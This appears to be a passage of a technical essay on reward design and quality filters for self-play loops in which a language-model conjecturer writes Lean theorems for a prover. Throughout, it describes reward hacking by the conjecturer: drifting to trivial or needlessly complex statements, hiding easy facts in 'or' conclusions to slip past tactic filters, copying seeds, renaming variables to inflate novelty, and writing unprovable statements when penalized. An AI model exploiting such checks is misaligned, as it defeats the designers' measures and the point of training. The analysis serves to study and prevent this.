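When the conjecturer is rewarded for provability, it learns to propose mostly the easiest kind of statement that passes the filter. By round five, one-tactic statements make up 87% of its output with no filter, and wrapped statements make up 95% with a weak filter. Useful statements are the easiest kind left only when the filter is strong.

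With the difficulty reward, the ratio of needlessly complex statements to useful ones grows by a factor of 0.8 / 0.6 = 4/3 every round. No filter changes this, because no filter catches either kind. The ratio starts at 1/4 and passes 1 in round five, when it reaches (1/4) × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 1.05. A strong filter helps a lot in round one but hardly at all by round five, when the reward has already removed the easy statements.

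A filter's systematic mistakes matter more than their number suggests. Suppose the strong filter misses one in a hundred one-tactic statements, always because of the same wording. Statements with that wording start with a share of 0.5%, but the provability reward multiplies them by 0.9 each round and the useful statements by 0.4, so they overtake the useful ones in round five. If the misses were random, the conjecturer would have no wording to learn, and one-tactic statements would disappear because their average reward would be only 0.009.

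The result for the difficulty reward depends on the assumption that complex statements are harder for the prover than useful ones, yet still solvable. The model also leaves out the prover's learning and uses one full imitation per round, which is much faster than real training.

### STP's rule about proof length

In the toy model, the solve-rate limit of 1/4 in STP, Dong and Ma's system, would exclude the useful statements and keep only the needlessly complex ones. Dong and Ma use the length rule mentioned earlier, which they call an elegancy filter, to discourage artificially hard conjectures with complicated goals. It drops the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratio of shortest-proof length to statement length.

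Three invented examples show what the ratio measures:

- An 80-character statement with the 8-character proof `norm_num` has a ratio of 0.1.
- A 400-character statement with a 60-character proof has a ratio of 0.15.
- An 80-character statement with a 160-character proof has a ratio of 2.

The rule is likely to drop long-winded statements, as intended, but it will also drop statements that a single tactic closes, and to that extent it works as an automation filter. Because it uses the shortest accepted proof, a single `norm_num` proof is enough to identify a statement as easy, even if the other proofs are long.

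Unlike a real automation filter, the rule can't detect a one-tactic proof that the prover never wrote. STP's training makes such cases less likely by weighting a proof of length L by e^(−0.001L), so a proof of length 1,000 counts about 37% as much as a very short one.

Padding a statement with extra clauses also affects the two kinds of filter differently. It can keep a tactic from closing an easy statement, but it lowers the ratio of proof length to statement length used in STP unless the proof grows as well. But the ratio favours any short statement with a long proof, even if the proof is routine. One of Dong and Ma's sample proofs shows that 24 divides p² − q² for primes p ≥ q ≥ 5. It lists eight possible remainders for each prime and uses `simp` and `omega` to check the combinations. The proof is several times as long as the statement, so the statement would score well.

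Dong and Ma don't report how the conjectures change without this rule. In the last round, STP still produced some odd ones, such as the claim that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, and Dong and Ma note that the inequality isn't tight.

In early experiments, they also saw the conjecturer narrow its subject matter to mostly algebraic manipulation after several rounds, even when the seeds included number theory. They now reweight the selected conjectures to match the unproved statements in their dataset. Each unproved statement gives its weight to the most similar conjecture, measured by the model's internal representations, up to a cap for each conjecture. A conjecture that is not the closest match for any unproved statement gets no weight.

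An automation filter could cause a similar narrowing, because tactics are stronger in some subjects than in others, though no one has measured this effect. At the `aesop` rates given earlier for MathlibLemma (4.1% in foundational areas and 10.8% in abstract ones), the filter would favour foundational areas by a factor of 0.959 / 0.892 ≈ 1.075 each round if nothing else differed. Their share relative to abstract areas would double in about ten rounds. The conjecturer would move toward subjects with weaker automation, which don't necessarily have better problems.

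### What happened without a quality score

Bailey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about complex statements. The quality score in their loop comes from a model that they call the Guide. It rates a conjecture's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and it records whether any hypotheses are redundant (1 if so, 0 if not). The score is

max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

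except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Several unrelated clauses joined by "or" are enough for a complexity of 3.

This formula penalizes complexity much more than triviality. A trivial, irrelevant lemma with a simple conclusion and no redundant hypotheses gets 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 points out of 8. Removing easy statements therefore depends mostly on the solve rate.

Without the Guide, more than 80% of conjectures came to have an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. Their conclusions also grew, on average, to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

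The conjecturer without the Guide also produced far more statements that the prover could train on, yet the prover solved fewer targets at every point in training. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gap of 1.6 percentage points, about 53 of the 3,323 targets, is not much larger than the 1.1% by which the estimate varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The collapse therefore had a fairly mild effect on the prover, even though it changed the form of the conjectures dramatically.

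Two further versions separate the effect of training the conjecturer from that of showing it a target.

| Version | Sees a target | Guide | Conjecturer trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | yes | yes | yes | solved the most targets |
| No Guide | yes | no | yes | second, despite the long conclusions |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | third, as the prover outgrew the conjectures |
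| No target shown | no | no | yes | no better than training without conjectures |

The frozen conjecturer couldn't drift toward complexity, but it also couldn't adapt as the prover improved, and the number of conjectures suitable for training fell over time. In this experiment, it did worse than the conjecturer that adapted, even though that one drifted toward complexity.

The version without a target had instructions to write a theorem that was "non-trivial, but not too difficult to prove", not just an easy identity. It wrote many statements that were hard for the prover, but they didn't help with the targets. The version without the Guide had the same reward and did much better, so showing the conjecturer a target seems to matter more than asking for non-trivial statements.

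Would an automation filter have stopped the long "or" conclusions? It would catch some of them. This invented example hides an easy fact among irrelevant alternatives:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) :
    0 < x + y ^ 2 ∨ x * y > 3 ∨ x ^ 3 < y := by
  left
  positivity
```

`positivity` proves the first alternative, but it doesn't accept a goal made of several alternatives, so a filter that runs only `positivity` lets the statement through. A stronger filter would try each alternative separately. It would still let through complex statements whose alternatives are all hard to prove, and a difficulty reward favours these statements if the prover solves them only occasionally.

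Wrapping also gets past the heuristics that Ahuja and colleagues use to deny credit for trivial subgoals. In one sample proof, the model has to show that one system of modal logic is weaker than another. By a library lemma, this follows if the first system's axioms are among the second's. The model states this implication as one subgoal and the fact about the axioms as another, then combines them. Both subgoals earn credit, although the first only repeats the library lemma for this case.

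### What happened when the reward favoured copies

The near-copies in *CompassPlay*, which reached 96% of the eligible conjectures, came from a different reward. That reward was the cosine similarity between the training gradients of the conjecture's proof and the seed's proof. The conjecturer is given the seed, and repeating it is the surest way to match its gradient.

The remedy was to multiply the reward by a novelty factor:

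reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct tokens that the conjecture and the seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each has 20 distinct tokens and they share 19, J is 19/21 ≈ 0.90, so the novelty factor is about 0.10. With the novelty factor, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

A conjecturer could raise this factor without changing the mathematics by renaming more variables. Renaming 5 of the 20 tokens would lower J to 15/25 = 0.6 and raise the factor to 0.4. The conjecturer hadn't learned to do this as of round 40, when an audit that ignored names found that only 1.0% of conjectures were renamed seeds, compared with 77.5% without the factor.

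Removing the copies was not enough to make the conjectures more useful. *CompassPlay* also tested each part of the reward alone and compared the average number of targets solved over rounds 15 to 115 with the average under a plain difficulty reward.

| Reward | Near-copies in round 115 | Targets solved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
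| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

With the novelty factor alone, the conjecturer stopped producing copies, but the prover solved fewer targets than with the difficulty reward. With the cosine alone, the conjecturer produced mostly copies, yet the prover still did slightly better than with the difficulty reward. These differences are small next to the roughly 2,000 targets solved by the end, and each reward was run only once, so the ranking could be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that removing a bad kind of statement is enough to make the rest useful. The same doubt applies to automation filters, which also remove a kind of statement without specifying what should replace it.

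### A theory of conjecturer diversity

Chen and Li show mathematically how a loop can prove more and more theorems without learning much. They treat theorems as points in a network, where two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same chance of proving each. The conjecturer starts from a theorem with a known proof and moves to a random neighbour. The loop discards the new theorem if the prover's chance of proving it is below a threshold. It never discards a theorem for being too easy, so the selection resembles a provability reward with no filter.

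Their main result is that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially if the network is well connected. This means that there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set A of theorems,

κ × (links from A to the rest of the network) ≥ (sum, over the theorems in A, of their numbers of neighbours)

For example, suppose that every theorem has three neighbours and the network has no loops. A set of n theorems then has at least n + 2 links to the outside, and its members have 3n neighbours in total, so κ = 3 works. If training errors are negligible, Chen and Li's lower bound on the number of provable theorems grows by a factor of

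1 / (1 − 1/(2κ²))² = (18/17)² ≈ 1.12

or 12%, per round.

Chen and Li note that this growth may consist of closely related theorems, such as ever more complex arithmetic problems. They say that Minimo, an earlier system that learned to conjecture and prove from scratch, also produced longer and more complicated conjectures instead of deeper ones. They therefore propose judging a prover by how many theorems lie within a few steps of those it can prove. Suppose that theorems form a long line, such as "k² + k is even for all k < n" for n = 100, 101, 102 and so on. If a prover can prove six consecutive theorems, eight theorems lie within one step, including those six. If the six are at least three steps apart, 18 do.

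Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses neighbours of a theorem from which random walks lead to different parts of the network. It needs a measure of similarity between theorems, which they show how to obtain from a trained embedding model. Their results are theorems about an idealized loop and don't establish that the network of real Lean statements is well connected.

In this model, strong filters may also have a drawback that Chen and Li don't discuss. Each accepted theorem becomes a starting point for the next round, so a filter that deletes all the easy theorems may cut the only path from one group of theorems to another. A designer can avoid this by keeping easy statements as seeds without rewarding them. The pipeline by Onda and colleagues already uses conjectures that `aesop` closes as seeds, but it doesn't show how this affects a conjecturer's learning, because it doesn't train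 o3, the model that writes its conjectures.

### Varying the strictness of a different filter

*Survive or Collapse* comes closest to a direct experiment on filter strength. One role writes Python programs and the other predicts their output. The filter, called a gate, accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The experiment weakened the gate by also admitting a fraction ε of the programs that failed this test.

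The main series tested seven values of ε, with a reward based only on how well the predictor's answers agreed with one another. Accuracy on new output-prediction problems was 0.674 with the strict gate, 0.668 at ε = 5% and 0.651 at ε = 20%, but fell to 0.004 at ε = 40%. Accuracy therefore hardly changed until the leak reached some point between 20% and 40%. In the training data, however, the gap between the reward and the true accuracy had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 at ε = 5%.

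An automation filter in Lean is unlikely to produce the same sharp drop. The programs that got through the filter were harmful because they had no reliable correct answer, and the predictor could earn a high reward for agreeing on a wrong one. A trivial Lean statement that gets through mostly wastes compute.

A second task in the paper is a better match for Lean. It uses a small language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. When the reward also depended on the correct answer, removing the gate did not cause a collapse. The paper calls the gate redundant in this case, but accuracy rose from about 0.53 before training to 0.61 with the gate, while the run without it ended at 0.50 and showed no measurable learning.

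The leak in these experiments was also random, with each invalid program equally likely to get through, so the writer couldn't learn which ones would pass. An automation filter makes the same mistake every time it sees the same form of statement, and a conjecturer can learn which forms get through. In Porto's test, for example, an easy theorem exceeded `aesop`'s budget because its wording was more complicated. A random leak of 5% might therefore be harmless, while a systematic leak of the same size, as in the toy model, might be serious.

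### Rejection, zero reward or a penalty

When a filter catches a statement, the designer can leave it out of the conjecturer's training batch, give it a reward of zero, or give it a negative reward.

If the loop trains the conjecturer only on its better statements, weighted by reward, the first two options are the same because a statement with zero weight has no effect. STP works this way, training only on the conjectures it selects.

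The options differ if the training method compares rewards within a batch, as GRPO does. Take eight conjectures, of which the filter closes four. Two of the others have a reward of 0.5 and two have 0.75. The advantages are then:

| Treatment of the four closed statements | Closed | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the batch | none | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Reward of 0 | −0.96 | +0.58 | +1.35 |
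| Reward of −1 | −0.99 | +0.84 | +1.15 |

Leaving out the statements that automation proves gives the conjecturer no direct reason to stop writing them, and it pushes the model away from acceptable statements that are only weaker than others in the batch. Giving the proved statements zero reward discourages them and still clearly separates the weaker remaining statements from the stronger ones. A penalty of −1 narrows that separation, because most of the contrast is then between statements that automation proves and those it doesn't.

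Penalizing conjectures that the filter closes has a worse side effect if false statements still get zero. Suppose the filter closes four of eight conjectures, and of the other four, two are false and two get a reward of 0.75 each. With a penalty of −1, the mean reward is (−4 + 0 + 1.5) / 8 ≈ −0.31. The false statements are above the mean, so training makes them more likely. If closed conjectures get zero instead, the mean is about 0.19 and the false statements are below it. A conjecturer penalized for triviality could therefore learn to write statements that nobody can prove, which are easy to produce and always pass the filter.

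Giving unsolved statements the same penalty removes this incentive. *CompassPlay* does this in its coding experiments, where a problem gets a fixed penalty if the other model always or never solves it. In Lean, it leaves such conjectures out of the batch instead. It doesn't compare the two treatments on the same task.

Bailey and colleagues rescale rewards by another formula, (r − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest rewards in the batch. With this formula, too, leaving out statements can change the rewards of those that remain. If the rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the 0.25 is rescaled to 1/3. If the statement with zero reward is left out, 0.25 becomes the minimum and is rescaled to 0. Their loop avoids this problem by keeping unsolved and too-easy conjectures in the batch with a reward of zero.

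### Strengthening the filter during training

The toy model suggests that, with a provability reward, it is risky to start with a weak filter and strengthen it as the prover improves. After ten rounds with the weak filter, only 0.3% of the conjectures are useful, so the strong filter rejects nearly everything when the designer switches to it. The model recovers in the next round because it rescales the shares at once, but a real conjecturer would have very few examples to learn from. With a difficulty reward, the switch has little effect because wrapped statements have almost disappeared by then.

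The filter can be strong from the start, even if the prover needs easy statements early on, as long as the designer uses separate rules for the conjecturer and the prover, as in the previous section.

*Survive or Collapse* tested the opposite change, raising the leak rate ε from 0 to 5% after 150 steps with the strict gate. The run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Training with a 5% leak from the start reached 0.668, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Either the timing matters in a way the paper doesn't explain, or single runs vary a lot. The paper leaves open whether adjusting the strictness during training could help.

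Some existing loops already adjust themselves. STP, for example, always drops the lowest 20% by length ratio, so its threshold rises if the conjecturer's statements improve. Bailey and colleagues instead made adjustments by hand before their main runs, reading the conjectures from a long test run and rewriting the Guide's instructions to mark down statements with the flaws they found. They expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of conjecture that helps will change as the prover learns.

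With an automation filter, a designer could look for the same warning signs by running a second, much stronger filter each round on a random sample of the conjectures that passed the ordinary one. If the stronger filter proves 10% of a sample of 400, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 20% over several rounds would be easy to detect. Such a rise would suggest that the conjecturer was learning to write easy statements in forms that the ordinary filter misses. The designer could then give the ordinary filter the tactics that proved those statements.

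Additions to the list can also come from the prover's own proofs. If `left` followed by `positivity` proves hundreds of conjectures in a round, the designer can add that pair of steps. This would close the gaps that the conjecturer is using, but the designer would have to limit these additions. If every proof that the prover writes often went onto the list, the filter would eventually reject whole families of theorems that need a standard technique, including some that a weaker prover could still learn from.

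Testing all this directly would take about 84,000 GPU-hours. In *CompassPlay*, one Lean run of 150 rounds with the difficulty reward took 4,652 GPU-hours, and comparing no filter, a weak filter and a strong filter under both kinds of reward, with three runs per combination, would take 18 such runs. Shorter runs might miss the effect, because in Bailey and colleagues' experiment the collapse into long "or" conclusions appeared only after about four million proof attempts, which is at least 75 rounds of their loop.
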